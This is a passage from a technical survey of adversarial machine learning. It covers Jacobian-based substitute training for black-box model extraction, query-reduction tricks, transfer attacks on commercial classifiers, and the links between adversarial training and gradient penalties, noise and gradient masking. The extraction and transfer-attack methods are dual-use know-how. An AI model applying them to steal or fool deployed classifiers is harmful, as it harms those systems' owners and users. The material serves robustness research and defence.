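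1. Collect a small set of inputs, for example ten images per class.
2. Have the target label every input that has no label yet.
3. Train the substitute on the labelled set.
4. For each input x, take the class c that the target assigned to it, and make a new input x′ = x + λ · sign(∇p_c(x)).
5. Add the new inputs to the set and return to step 2.

Here p_c is the substitute's probability for class c, and λ is now a step size instead of a penalty weight. The gradient ∇p_c is one row of the Jacobian of the probabilities, which gives the method its name. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that only the substitute has to be differentiable, so the target can be a decision tree.

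Papernot and colleagues reasoned that a substitute needs more labelled examples in the directions where its output changes fastest. A step in such a direction leads towards a decision boundary if it lowers the score of the assigned class. Suppose the substitute is the two-input classifier from the earlier sections, with margin 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 0.85, and the target assigns the first class to (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is 0.35. A step of 0.1 in each coordinate that lowers the first class's score leads to (0.4, 0.6), where the margin is −0.35, across the substitute's boundary. If the target assigns the second class to this new input, the target's boundary also runs between the two inputs. If the target assigns the first class, the substitute is wrong there, and the next round of training will push the substitute's boundary away from (0.5, 0.5).

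However, the published formula with a positive λ *raises* the score of the assigned class. In the example it leads to (0.6, 0.4), where the margin is 1.05 and the label gives less information about the boundary. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), a study of attacks that copy models and how to detect them, describes the step as FGSM on the substitute. FGSM follows the gradient of the loss, which points in the opposite direction to ∇p_c. The claim that the method samples near boundaries is therefore true of the *PRADA* version, but true of the original only when λ is negative.

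### The first experiments

For their main test, Papernot and colleagues uploaded MNIST digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a network automatically and kept its design hidden. The resulting target was 94.97% accurate. They trained one substitute starting from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. They augmented each set over six rounds with λ = 0.1.

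The substitutes were only 81.20% and 67.00% accurate, but at ε = 0.3 the target misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM images made on the first and 78.72% of those made on the second. On German traffic signs, with a target trained for the study, the rates were between 64.24% and 69.03%. The least accurate of the three traffic-sign substitutes caused about as many errors as the others or more, so a substitute need not be accurate to be useful to an attacker. The perturbations were large, though, since a limit of 0.3 is nearly ten times the 8/255 common in tests on CIFAR-10.

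Papernot and colleagues concluded that the substitute's architecture matters little, but their figures for digits at ε = 0.4 suggest it may matter more. The rate ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%, and the three lowest rates all came from substitutes without convolutional layers.

### Alternating steps and fewer queries

Each round of augmentation doubles the dataset, so starting from n inputs, ρ rounds require n · 2^ρ labels. For 100 inputs and 9 rounds, that is 100 × 2⁹ = 51,200 labels. Needing so many labels is a problem for an attacker who pays for each query or wants to avoid notice.

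Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, reduced the number with reservoir sampling, which picks a fixed number of items from a list at random so that each has the same chance. The first σ rounds proceed as before, and each later round augments only κ inputs. The total is then

n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ)

With σ = 3 and κ = 400, the first three rounds need 800 labels and the other six need 2,400. The total of 3,200 is one sixteenth of the original number.

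They also reversed the sign of λ every three rounds. They suggest this helps because repeated steps in one direction push pixel values out of the valid range, where clipping cancels the change. The negative steps also move inputs towards the substitute's boundary, which may explain part of the improvement.

They tested both changes on five kinds of target, all trained on handwritten digits, with a neural network as the substitute. The table gives the share of test images to which the substitute and target assigned the same label after nine rounds.

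| Target | Original loop (51,200 labels) | Alternating steps (51,200 labels) | Alternating steps and sampling (3,200 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78.01% | 89.28% | 82.90% |
| Logistic regression | 82.17% | 89.16% | 83.33% |
| Support vector machine | 79.68% | 83.79% | 77.22% |
| Decision tree | 62.75% | 61.10% | 48.62% |
| Nearest neighbours | 81.83% | 85.67% | 82.46% |

Alternating the steps helped for every target except the decision tree. With sampling added, the substitute needed far fewer labels than the original loop's substitute and still agreed slightly more often with three of the five targets. The network target had the same architecture as the substitute, which may have made it easier to imitate.

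The follow-up also attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. With a logistic regression substitute and only 800 queries, FGSM images at ε = 0.3 fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. Amazon's documentation indicated that its classifier was also a logistic regression, which is especially easy to attack.

### Substitutes as a test of defences

Attacks through a substitute model are another way to check for gradient masking, like the transferred examples in the Swin-B experiments. If the substitute attacks succeed more often than direct attacks, the direct attacks have missed adversarial examples.

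Papernot and colleagues used this comparison on two defences, defensive distillation and training on FGSM examples. Direct FGSM mostly failed against distillation, but FGSM images made on a substitute succeeded at every distillation temperature they tried. For a network trained on FGSM examples at ε = 0.15 and attacked at 0.3, direct FGSM succeeded on 10.12% of images and the substitute attack on 38.54%. When they trained at ε = 0.3, the two rates were 0.91% and 1.31%, so the comparison gave no sign of masking at that perturbation size.

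Other researchers used the substitute attack to support claims that their defences were robust, but the attack may fail only because the substitute is a poor copy. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, ran the 2016 procedure on thermometer encoding, a defence that converts each pixel value into a discrete code. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 1% of images with perturbations of 8/255 and 69% with perturbations of 64/255, a size that made the images hard even for people to recognise.

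Hashemi and colleagues then trained substitutes on the target's logits for many noisy copies of the images they wanted to attack. Their attack succeeded on every image, with much smaller perturbations than the 2016 procedure needed to succeed on 69%. This shows that the low success rates were no evidence of robustness. It doesn't identify what was wrong with the 2016 procedure, because the new attack used logits, which carry more information than labels, took many steps, and checked its progress against the target.

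### Larger images and networks

Juuti and colleagues repeated the original procedure with ten starting images per class and more than 100,000 queries. They measured agreement between substitute and target with an F-score averaged over classes, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. The score was 95.1% on handwritten digits but only 16.9% on traffic signs, which are in colour and have 43 classes. Unlike the 2016 experiment, theirs ensured that no physical sign appeared in both the attacker's set and the test set.

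They then varied the training settings and how they generated inputs. The table shows their results on traffic signs. Targeted transfer is the share of adversarial examples, made on the substitute with ε = 64/255, that the target assigned to a chosen wrong class.

| Procedure | Agreement | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| FGSM steps, tuned training | 39.6% | 59.3% |
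| Iterated steps towards random classes, tuned training | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| Random colour changes, tuned training | 63.9% | 9.5% |

Much of the original method's weakness came from its fixed learning rate and short training. Choosing these settings by cross-validation raised agreement by 22.7 points without changing the kind of gradient step. Stepping towards randomly chosen classes added another 11.2 points. Juuti and colleagues explain that plain FGSM steps tend to produce overlapping inputs if the substitute changes little between rounds. In the two-input example, a second step from (0.4, 0.6) would return to (0.5, 0.5) if the target had assigned the second class to the new input.

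Random colour changes, which use no gradient, gave the best agreement on ordinary traffic signs but by far the worst transfer. On handwritten digits, the equivalent random changes in brightness did worse on both measures. The gradient therefore seems to help mainly by improving the substitute's knowledge of the boundary, which is useful for making adversarial examples, while the substitute can learn more about ordinary inputs from other data.

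Recent comparisons on larger networks support the second half of this claim. *Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a study of watermarks that let owners recognise stolen copies of their models, compared the random-class variant by Juuti and colleagues with Knockoff Nets, which has the target label natural images from a public dataset. The table gives the clean accuracy of copies of targets protected by one existing watermark, MEA-Defender. CUB-200 is a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species.

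| Target | Target's accuracy | What the attacker used | Natural images | Random-class variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 90.12% | Probabilities | 88.15% | 85.82% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 90.12% | Labels only | 83.16% | 76.33% |
| CUB-200, ResNet-50 | 82.67% | Probabilities | 74.08% | 62.50% |
| CUB-200, ResNet-50 | 82.67% | Labels only | 50.91% | 32.86% |

Natural images worked better in every case, and the gap was widest for the bird images when only labels were available, the case closest to the 2016 setting. One likely reason is that small steps produce many variants of the same pictures, whereas a large public dataset gives the substitute new shapes and backgrounds to learn from. The original procedure would probably have done even worse, given its results on traffic signs.

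Newer methods also struggle to beat attacks that use natural images as queries. *DivQAT* (2025) reports that Knockoff Nets outperform other leading extraction attacks despite their simplicity, and that attacks that train a generator to produce queries can need millions of queries. Ready-made image generators may change this. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), a substitute trained on images from a diffusion model reached 81.58% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries, compared with 12.57% for an attack that trains its own generator.

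These tests measure accuracy on ordinary images, which matters most to someone who wants to use the stolen model. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) distinguishes this aim from making a faithful copy to study the target's weaknesses, and assigns the 2016 procedure to the second aim. The results of Xu and colleagues therefore show that the procedure is a poor way to reproduce a classifier's accuracy, but they don't measure how well its adversarial examples transfer.

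### Fresh labels and inherited labels

Like adversarial training with FGSM, Jacobian-based dataset augmentation moves training inputs along the sign of a gradient. It then gets a label for each new input from the target model, because the aim is to imitate that model, whereas adversarial training keeps the original image's label so that the prediction stays the same under small changes.

An altered image can either get a fresh label from the target or inherit the original image's label. The two rules produce the same training example wherever the target's prediction does not change. Suppose instead that the original image shows a 3 and the target classifies the altered one as an 8. With the fresh label, the substitute learns to classify the altered image as an 8 too, copying the target's mistake. A perfect copy would share all the target's adversarial examples. With the inherited label, the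 substitute learns to classify both images as a 3, which moves its decision boundary away from the original image.

Papernot and colleagues found evidence of such copying when they compared the loss gradients of substitute and target models on handwritten digits. The signs of the two gradients matched more often than they would by chance, particularly in the centre of the image, and the match improved over the rounds of augmentation.

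A robust target does not guarantee a robust copy either. In their test of the network trained on FGSM examples at ε = 0.3, direct FGSM attacks of the same size fooled the target on 0.91% of images and the substitute, which had learned from the target's labels, on 93.55%.

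## Training on inputs generated from gradients

A defender can alter inputs with the same kind of signed step as the 2016 imitation procedure and add them to the training data, usually with their original labels, so that the classifier learns to classify them correctly.

### The choices that define a method

A step can follow the gradient of the loss or of a single logit. Unlike the gradient of the correct logit, the loss gradient also reflects how the input affects the rival classes' logits. Suppose the correct logit has gradient (1, 1) and its only rival has gradient (2, −1). A signed step of size ε that lowers the correct logit decreases both inputs, which reduces that logit's margin over the rival by ε. A signed step of the same size along the loss gradient raises the first input and lowers the second, which reduces the margin by 3ε.

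Methods also differ in whether they use the raw gradient or only its signs. A raw step, x + s∇L, moves an input by a distance proportional to the gradient's norm, so images that the network classifies with high confidence hardly move. A signed step changes every input value by ε, except where the gradient is exactly zero.

The remaining choices are how many gradient steps to take and when to generate the inputs. One can generate them once from a fixed model or regenerate them as the weights change.

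| Method | Direction | Steps | Timing | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | Random | One | Every time an image appears | Original |
| One-off augmentation | Gradient of a fixed model | Usually one | Once, before training | Original |
| Imitation procedure of 2016 | Signed gradient of one class probability | One per round | Once per round, then stored | From the target model |
| FGSM training | Signed loss gradient | One | Every weight update | Original |
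| PGD training | Signed loss gradient, recomputed after each step | Several | Every weight update | Original |

### From a gradient step to a penalty

Training on a signed loss-gradient step is, to first order, the same as penalising the gradient's L1 norm. The step δ = ε sign(∇L) raises the linearised loss by the most that an L-infinity attacker can achieve, so

L(x + ε sign(∇L)) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₁

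In the two-input example with margin 0.35, a step of ε = 0.01 raises the loss by 0.0295, close to the estimate ε‖∇L‖₁ = 0.0289. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and altered images equal weight, which halves the penalty to (ε/2)‖∇L‖₁.

A gradient penalty normally needs double backpropagation, but FGSM training does not. It treats the perturbation δ as a constant and differentiates the loss at x + δ with respect to the weights. To first order, this derivative is the derivative of the loss at x plus the derivative of δ·∇L, where ∇L is the input gradient. Each entry of δ is ε times the sign of the matching entry of ∇L, so the second term equals the derivative of ε‖∇L‖₁. Small changes in the weights leave the signs of nonzero entries unchanged, so to first order, treating δ as a constant does not change the update.

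A raw gradient step, s∇L, raises the loss by about s‖∇L‖₂². If training treats the step as a constant, however, the update follows the derivative of only half that amount, (s/2)‖∇L‖₂². Finlay and Oberman derived this same penalty from an attacker whose objective includes a quadratic term that penalises larger perturbations.

For an attacker limited to perturbations of size δ, Finlay and Oberman give the first-order estimate of the loss as ℓ(x) + (1/δ)‖∇ℓ(x)‖_*. The factor should be δ, as their own earlier bound on the loss implies. With a gradient norm of 20 and δ = 0.01, the attacker can raise the loss by about 0.2, but the printed formula gives an increase of 2,000. It would also make the penalty grow as the attacker becomes weaker.

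The equivalence works in the other direction too. One can approximate a gradient norm by moving the input a small distance h in the attack direction d and dividing the rise in loss by h. Adding ε times this estimate to the loss gives

(1 − ε/h) L(x) + (ε/h) L(x + hd)

When h = ε, this is the loss at the altered input alone, as in one-step adversarial training. A smaller h gives the loss at the altered input more weight and subtracts a multiple of the clean loss. For example, the weights are 100 and −99 when ε = 0.1 and h = 0.001. The same code can therefore implement a penalty or a form of augmentation, depending on h.

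### One-step training as total variation

In *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) describe one-step adversarial training as a total-variation penalty. Total variation, a measure from image processing, adds up the size of a function's gradient over its domain. They approximate it by averaging the norm of the loss gradient over the training images. FGSM corresponds to the penalty with the L1 norm, and a normalised L2 step corresponds to the penalty with the L2 norm.

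They compared FGSM training to an explicit L2 penalty of weight 0.01, using ResNeXt-34 residual networks on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The attack in the table can change an image by an L2 distance of at most 0.1.

| Dataset and training | Clean error | Error under attack | Average L2 norm of the loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 4.07% | 53.98% | 1.90 |
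| CIFAR-10, FGSM training | 3.87% | 23.26% | 1.10 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient penalty | 3.58% | 13.54% | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-100, undefended | 21.24% | 74.18% | 5.19 |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM training | 22.06% | 53.09% | 2.97 |
| CIFAR-100, gradient penalty | 21.57% | 53.77% | 2.86 |

On CIFAR-100, the two methods gave almost the same gradient norm and almost the same error under attack, as expected from the first-order argument. On CIFAR-10, the penalty did clearly better. This difference is consistent with the argument, because the methods penalised different norms, there is no reason to think their strengths matched, and an L2 attack favours an L2 penalty.

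Neither method helped much against larger attacks. With L-infinity perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the error was 92.74% after FGSM training and 98.34% with the penalty. Finlay and colleagues also added a penalty on the largest gradient norm in each batch, which approximates the Lipschitz constant. The best combination still had an error of 91.6%, compared with 54.2% for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The same combination did better against an L2 attack of size 100/255, with an error of 37.2% compared with about 90% for the PGD-trained network, which had been trained only against L-infinity attacks.

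### Several steps and the operator norm

An attack with several steps can change direction, and the matching penalty is no longer the norm of a single loss gradient. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proves that, under certain conditions, PGD training is equivalent to penalising an operator norm of the logits' Jacobian. This norm is the largest change in the logits that an input change of size one can cause.

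The proof compares PGD with the power method, a standard way to find the input direction that a matrix amplifies most. The power method multiplies a vector by the matrix J and then by its transpose, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. Similarly, PGD uses a forward pass to compute how the logits have moved, uses the attack's loss to turn this into a direction in logit space, and multiplies that direction by Jᵀ through backpropagation.

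Suppose J multiplies one input value by 10 and another by 1, and a random first step moves the logits in the direction (0.05, 0.95). Multiplying by Jᵀ gives (0.5, 0.95), and a step of length one in that direction moves the logits by 4.7. Multiplying this new logit movement by Jᵀ turns the next step almost entirely towards the first input value. A step of length one then moves the logits by 9.998, close to the maximum of 10. So a second step can help even when the network is exactly linear around the image, as long as the attack's loss is not linear in the logits.

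The theorem applies to ReLU networks if every perturbation of size ε stays within the linear region around the image. It also requires the attack to maximise the distance between the clean and altered logits, with a step size so large that each step depends only on the newest gradient. The input and logit norms can each be L1, L2 or L-infinity. Ordinary PGD training uses cross-entropy and a moderate step size, so the theorem covers a closely related method, not PGD training itself. The logit distance also includes equal shifts in all the logits, which cannot change the prediction.

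Roth and colleagues tested the L2 version on CIFAR-10, with a seven-layer convolutional network and a wide residual network. They chose the penalty's strength so that clean accuracy matched that of the adversarially trained network. Under ten-step attacks, the penalised and adversarially trained networks were equally robust across a range of perturbation sizes, and both were far more robust than a normally trained network. Penalising the weight matrices of individual layers instead had almost no effect. That penalty limits the product of the layers' largest amplifications, which may be much larger than the amplification at any real image.

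Training used the smallest attack size that fooled an undefended network on almost every image. Both kinds of robust network stayed close to linear up to that size, even in adversarial directions, so the equivalence held well beyond a single linear region. This is good evidence for small attacks but weaker evidence for larger ones, where even a robust network may be less linear.

Roth and colleagues also use the result to explain why loss-gradient penalties and FGSM training protect poorly against iterative attacks. Both methods rely on a single backward pass, which may approximate the most amplified direction poorly. Their measurements support part of this explanation, since adversarial perturbations aligned strongly with the most amplified directions. But the penalised Swin-B came within five points of its adversarially trained counterpart under AutoAttack, so a single backward pass can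 provide most of the benefit in some networks.

### Noise as a penalty

Training with random noise also penalises gradients, even though generating the noise doesn't require computing any. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) proves this for small noise added to the inputs. Tikhonov regularisation is a classical method of smoothing a function by penalising its squared derivatives.

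Let ξ be noise with mean zero and variance η² in each input value, uncorrelated between values. Averaging a second-order Taylor expansion of the loss over the noise removes the term that is linear in ξ, because positive and negative perturbations cancel. The quadratic terms remain. For a squared-error loss, ½ Σ_k (y_k − t_k)², where y_k is an output and t_k its target, one of these terms is

(η²/2) Σ_k ‖∇y_k‖₂²

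One term penalises the squared Frobenius norm of the outputs' Jacobian. The other term contains second derivatives of the outputs, multiplied by the errors y_k − t_k. It can be negative, so one cannot safely minimise it by itself.

Bishop shows that this second term drops out at the minimum of the total loss, assuming a large dataset and a network flexible enough to represent the average target for each input. At the minimum, the network outputs these averages to within order η², so its errors for each input average to almost zero, even if individual errors are large. The proof shows only that training with noise and training with the penalty have the same best solution to order η², so the two may follow different paths during training.

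For cross-entropy with a separate logistic output for each class, Bishop's penalty divides each squared derivative by y_k(1 − y_k). The derivative of a logistic output is y_k(1 − y_k) times the derivative of its logit a_k, so the penalty is the same as

(η²/2) Σ_k y_k(1 − y_k) ‖∇a_k‖₂²

The factor y_k(1 − y_k) is at most 1/4 and goes to zero as the output y_k approaches 0 or 1. Noise training with cross-entropy therefore regularises confident predictions only weakly. The same is true of the loss-gradient penalty, but not of a penalty on the full Jacobian of the logits. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) also describes the effect of such noise as a Tikhonov penalty on first derivatives.

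Finlay and Oberman state that training with Gaussian noise is equivalent to penalising the squared L2 norm of the gradient. For the *loss* gradient, this is true on average if the predicted probabilities match how often each label occurs. In the two-input example, the classes have probabilities 0.587 and 0.413. The squared norm of the loss gradient is 4.27 if the label is the first class and 8.60 if it is the second. Their probability-weighted average is 6.06, and Gaussian noise of variance η² raises the expected loss by η²/2 times this average.

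At η = 0.01 that rise is only 0.0003, about a hundredth of the 0.0295 from a signed loss-gradient step of the same size. The rise from noise is of order η², while the rise from an adversarial step is of order ε. This helps explain why training with uniform noise alone gave so little robustness to 20-step PGD in the JARN experiments.

### Noise aimed at chosen directions

Noise of equal size in every direction penalises all input derivatives equally. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) varies the size across directions to make a classifier less sensitive to shortcuts, cues such as background colour that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

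An encoder first compresses each image into a latent vector, a list of numbers that should each represent a separate feature. Pal and colleagues measure the absolute correlation v_i between each entry and the label, and treat highly correlated entries as likely shortcuts. They then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation αv_i to entry i. Training minimises the cross-entropy on the noisy vector plus the squared distance between the clean and noisy logits.

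For small α, they show that this adds a Jacobian penalty in which entry i has a weight proportional to α²v_i². An entry with a correlation of 0.9 therefore gets 81 times the weight of one with a correlation of 0.1. The cross-entropy contributes a part that weakens as predictions become confident, as in Bishop's analysis. The distance between logits contributes

α² Σ_i v_i² ‖∂z/∂h_i‖₂²

where h_i is entry i of the latent vector and z contains the logits. This part does not weaken with confidence, so the additional loss term makes up for a limitation of ordinary noise training.

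The expansion also contains a curvature term, which Pal and colleagues keep because they do not assume that training has reached its minimum. This term is zero where the logits are linear in the latent vector. The theorem requires the classifier to have three continuous derivatives near that vector, and a ReLU network has them only inside its linear regions.

The method usefully demonstrates that the shape of the noise determines the shape of the penalty, but it is not a defence against adversarial examples. The penalty limits sensitivity to the latent vector, but the encoder can still turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in that vector. The method's basic assumption, that shortcuts correlate with labels more strongly than genuine features do, also has no counterpart in pixel attacks.

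### Why inputs made once go stale

The equivalence between a signed step and a gradient penalty holds only if the step comes from the current model. Suppose an older model with loss L₀ supplied the altered inputs. To first order, training on them adds

ε sign(∇L₀)·∇L

to the loss of the new model. If training continues from the old weights, this equals ε‖∇L‖₁ at first. The network can then reduce it by changing the signs of its gradient entries, without making the gradient smaller.

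An attacker can then switch direction, as with a penalty that covers only one attack direction, and the classifier may end up weaker than before. In the two-input example, suppose retraining changes the margin gradient from (3, −4) to (4, 4) and keeps the margin at 0.35. The old attack no longer changes the margin, but lowering both inputs reaches the boundary at ε = 0.35/8 ≈ 0.044, down from 0.05 before retraining. The retrained classifier passes a test on the stored examples but is easier to attack.

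Retraining won't necessarily produce such a solution, but the stored examples don't rule it out. Regenerating the examples does rule it out, because the next FGSM step would lower both inputs and expose the new weakness. Storing examples from several models would at least partly cover more directions, but the new model could still have its own weaknesses.

An attack can lose strength when its gradients come from another network. In the Swin-B experiments, the penalised network's accuracy was almost ten points higher under transferred PGD examples than under direct PGD. Stale training examples are probably weakened in a similar way. The experiments did not involve retraining, so they cannot show how much robustness regenerating the examples adds. A direct comparison would train two identical networks on the same number of altered inputs, regenerate the inputs for only one network, and then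 attack each network with its own gradients.

### A test on time series

Sarkar, Raj and Iyengar (2019) tested one-off augmentation more directly, outside image classification, in *ODE guided Neural Data Augmentation Techniques for Time Series Data*. They used eight datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled time series. They generated altered series, added them to the training data with their original labels, and trained a classifier on the combined data.

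They use the term "input gradient" for the slope of a series over time, dz/dt, which has nothing to do with the classifier. A small neural network learned this slope from each series. One method added the slope itself, limited to the range from −β to β:

z′(t) = z(t) + clamp(dz/dt)

A variant used only its sign:

z′(t) = z(t) + ε sign(dz/dt)

The value of β was 0.33, and ε was a random number between 0 and 0.33. The series had a range of about 6, so each value changed by at most 5.5% of that range.

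Their "output gradient" method is closer to FGSM. It takes the direction of the change from the derivative of the classifier's output g with respect to the series, and the size from the slope:

z′(t) = z(t) + sign(dg/dz) · |clamp(dz/dt)|

Sarkar and colleagues do not specify which output g stands for. They write that this direction maximises the cross-entropy, which would be true to first order if g were the loss but false if g were the correct class's score. As a control, they replaced the classifier's signs with random ones and kept the sizes the same.

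The classifier was a residual network with nine convolutional layers in three blocks, followed by a layer that averages over time and a softmax. Its design and the results without augmentation came from *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019), which had tested attacks on such networks on all 85 datasets in the archive. FGSM reduced the networks' accuracy by 43.2% on average. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM), which like PGD takes repeated signed steps, reduced it by 56.89%.

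The table lists accuracy under FGSM first, then under BIM. The slope methods column shows the variant that Sarkar and colleagues selected for each dataset.

| Dataset | No augmentation | Slope of the series | Random signs | Classifier's signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CricketX | 35.4% / 20.8% | 47.95% / 38.72% | 41.54% / 31.03% | 72.31% / 72.05% |
| CricketZ | 27.7% / 16.2% | 43.33% / 34.87% | 34.87% / 27.95% | 42.82% / 37.18% |
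| 50Words | 17.1% / 8.8% | 38.46% / 29.23% | 33.63% / 26.59% | 67.25% / 52.97% |
| UWaveGestureLibrary_X | 32.1% / 11.1% | 46.76% / 20.91% | 56.53% / 34.09% | 71.19% / 55.05% |
| InsectWingbeatSound | 17.7% / 15.7% | 25.81% / 21.72% | 26.06% / 23.79% | 39.14% / 38.13% |
| Adiac | 3.1% / 1.5% | 6.39% / 3.84% | 17.14% / 11.76% | 45.27% / 25.83% |
| TwoLeadECG | 5.3% / 0.4% | 14.05% / 7.64% | 17.38% / 6.85% | 61.98% / 31.69% |
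| UWaveGestureLibrary_Y | 27.7% / 14.9% | 36.24% / 17.64% | 35.21% / 17.61% | 57.96% / 47.35% |
| Average | 20.8% / 11.2% | 32.4% / 21.8% | 32.8% / 22.5% | 57.2% / 45.0% |

In the control, random signs doubled the average accuracy under BIM from 11.2% to 22.5%, and the slope methods did no better. Using the classifier's signs doubled it again, to 45.0%. Both sets of perturbations were the same size, so the additional 22.5 points must come from the direction. Clean accuracy averaged 77.6% with the classifier's signs and 76.5% without augmentation.

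An additional loss term raised average accuracy further, to 63.3% under FGSM and 52.5% under BIM. The term pulls together the network's internal representations of a series and its altered copy, and pushes those of other classes away. The largest gain was on CricketZ, where accuracy under BIM rose from 37.18% to 66.15%.

How much robustness these figures show depends on which model supplied the attack gradients. Sarkar and colleagues do not state whether they recomputed the attacks on the retrained networks. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had published adversarial series for every dataset, computed on their own networks. If Sarkar and colleagues tested on those, the table measures resistance to transferred attacks, and attacks computed on the retrained networks might do much more damage.

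The CricketX results give some reason to doubt the measured robustness. On the network without augmentation, BIM was much stronger than FGSM, reducing accuracy to 20.8% rather than 35.4%. On the network with the classifier's signs and the additional loss term, BIM was slightly weaker, with accuracy at 76.41% compared with 75.90% under FGSM. An iterative attack on the network itself should normally be at least as strong as a single step of the same total size. Either gradient masking or the use of attacks transferred from another network would explain the reversal.

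The training perturbations may also have been larger than the attacks. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used ε = 0.1 for their attacks, while the altered training series could differ from the originals by up to 0.33. The study is therefore good evidence that gradient signs make better augmentation than random signs, but weak evidence that examples generated once can protect a network against an attacker who knows its new weights.

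### Perturbations with a natural structure

An adversarial perturbation of an image usually looks like noise, so a network trained on it has to learn to handle changes that may never occur in ordinary photographs. *Data Augmentation via Structured Adversarial Perturbations* (Luo, Mobahi and Bengio, 2020) instead uses the loss gradient to choose among natural changes, with the goal of improving clean accuracy.

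One of their methods warps the image. Moving the content of an image by a small amount changes each pixel according to the local slope of the brightness, so the chain rule converts the loss gradient into a preferred direction of movement for every pixel. Let d_x be the loss gradient multiplied, pixel by pixel, by the horizontal slope of the image. The horizontal movement is then

−(1/α)(I + γP)⁻¹ d_x

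and the vertical movement has the same form. The constant α limits the size of the movement, and the matrix P penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. A larger γ therefore gives a smoother warp. The matrix inverse is the same for all images of a given size.

The other method changes colours and tries to preserve edges. It looks for the colour change that raises the loss most, subject to a penalty on changes in how strongly each pixel differs from its neighbours. The penalty is heaviest where the original has no edge. In an example with a toy cow, such a colour change reduced a network's confidence in the correct class from 87.29% to 61.16%.

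Repeating even a smooth warp can invalidate the label. A network still recognised a photograph of a rugby ball with 97.94% confidence after one warp. After ten warps, the ball was so flat that the network classified it as a ski, and a person could no longer recognise it either.

Luo and colleagues trained wide residual networks from scratch and fine-tuned a smaller pretrained network, averaging each result over ten runs. They compared their methods with AutoAugment and RandAugment, two established systems that combine ordinary image changes. The table shows results for the most accurate network with and without structured perturbations.

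| Experiment | Best without | Best with | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 95.70% | 95.86% | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100, from scratch | 77.41% | 77.45% | 0.04 |
| STL-10, from scratch | 88.75% | 88.84% | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 97.52% | 97.60% | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-100, fine-tuned | 85.68% | 85.87% | 0.19 |
| STL-10, fine-tuned | 97.55% | 97.61% | 0.06 |

The gains are tiny, and choosing the best of several combinations probably exaggerates them. Some combinations reduced accuracy, such as adding warps to RandAugment on CIFAR-100, which lowered it from 74.56% to 70.14%. The clearest benefit came on STL-10, another image dataset, where adding colour changes to basic augmentation alone raised accuracy from 84.60% to 86.11%.

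Luo and colleagues measured only the clean accuracy of these networks and did not test them under attack. Training on a warp probably gives only limited protection, because to first order it penalises the loss gradient along that warp, while an L-infinity attacker can use the much larger set of perturbations that no smooth warp produces.

### Steps on text embeddings

Text poses a different problem because a word cannot be changed by a small amount. A language model represents each word, or part of a word, by an index in its vocabulary. Adding 0.01 to an index is meaningless, and neighbouring indices can belong to unrelated words. The model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each index, and the loss is differentiable with respect to that vector.

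Gradient-based augmentation for text therefore usually takes its step in the embeddings. With an L2 limit of ε, it replaces the embeddings e of a passage by

e + ε ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂

where ∇L is now the loss gradient with respect to the embeddings. To first order, this adds ε times the gradient's L2 norm to the loss, as it does for images. Training can keep the original label and regenerate the step at every update.

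Moving a word's embedding along the gradient generally produces a vector that does not belong to any word. Suppose a word has the embedding (0.2, 0.7) and its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary, at a distance of 0.5, has (0.5, 0.3). A step of length 0.1 stops well short of the neighbour, so rounding to the nearest word returns the original. The altered embeddings can still help to train a smoother classifier, but nobody can enter them as text.

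A real attacker has to replace, insert or delete words. For a replacement, the gradient estimates the change in loss as ∇L·(e′ − e), where e and e′ are the embeddings of the old and new words. In the example, the distance between these embeddings is five times the length of the training step, so the linear estimate may be poor, and training within a distance of 0.1 does not cover the replacement. Measuring accuracy under small changes to the embeddings therefore cannot replace a test with changed words.

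## Gradient masking, curvature and other causes of failure

A gradient penalty controls the slope of the loss at the training images, but an attacker can move to any point within the perturbation limit. Gradient methods often fail because of how the loss changes between the original image and that point.

### A loss that is flat at the image and steep beyond it

Suppose an image moves by a distance t along one direction, and the loss is

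L(t) = 0.1 − 0.01t

up to t = 0.01, after which it climbs with a slope of 500. At the image itself, where t = 0, the slope is only −0.01, so a gradient penalty has almost nothing to reduce. With a perturbation limit of 4/255 ≈ 0.0157, an attacker who follows the gradient moves to t = −0.0157, where the loss is still 0.100. At t = +0.0157 the loss is about 2.94, and the correct class's probability has fallen from 90% to 5%.

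This is gradient masking. More PGD steps from the image do not help, because the slope keeps pointing away from the adversarial example. An attack that compares the loss at both ends of the range would find the steep side immediately. A random PGD start lands on the steep part 18% of the time, so ten random starts have an 86% chance of reaching it at least once. But with thousands of input values, the steep region can take up a tiny share of the allowed range, which makes random starts much less reliable.

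### Defensive distillation and obfuscated gradients

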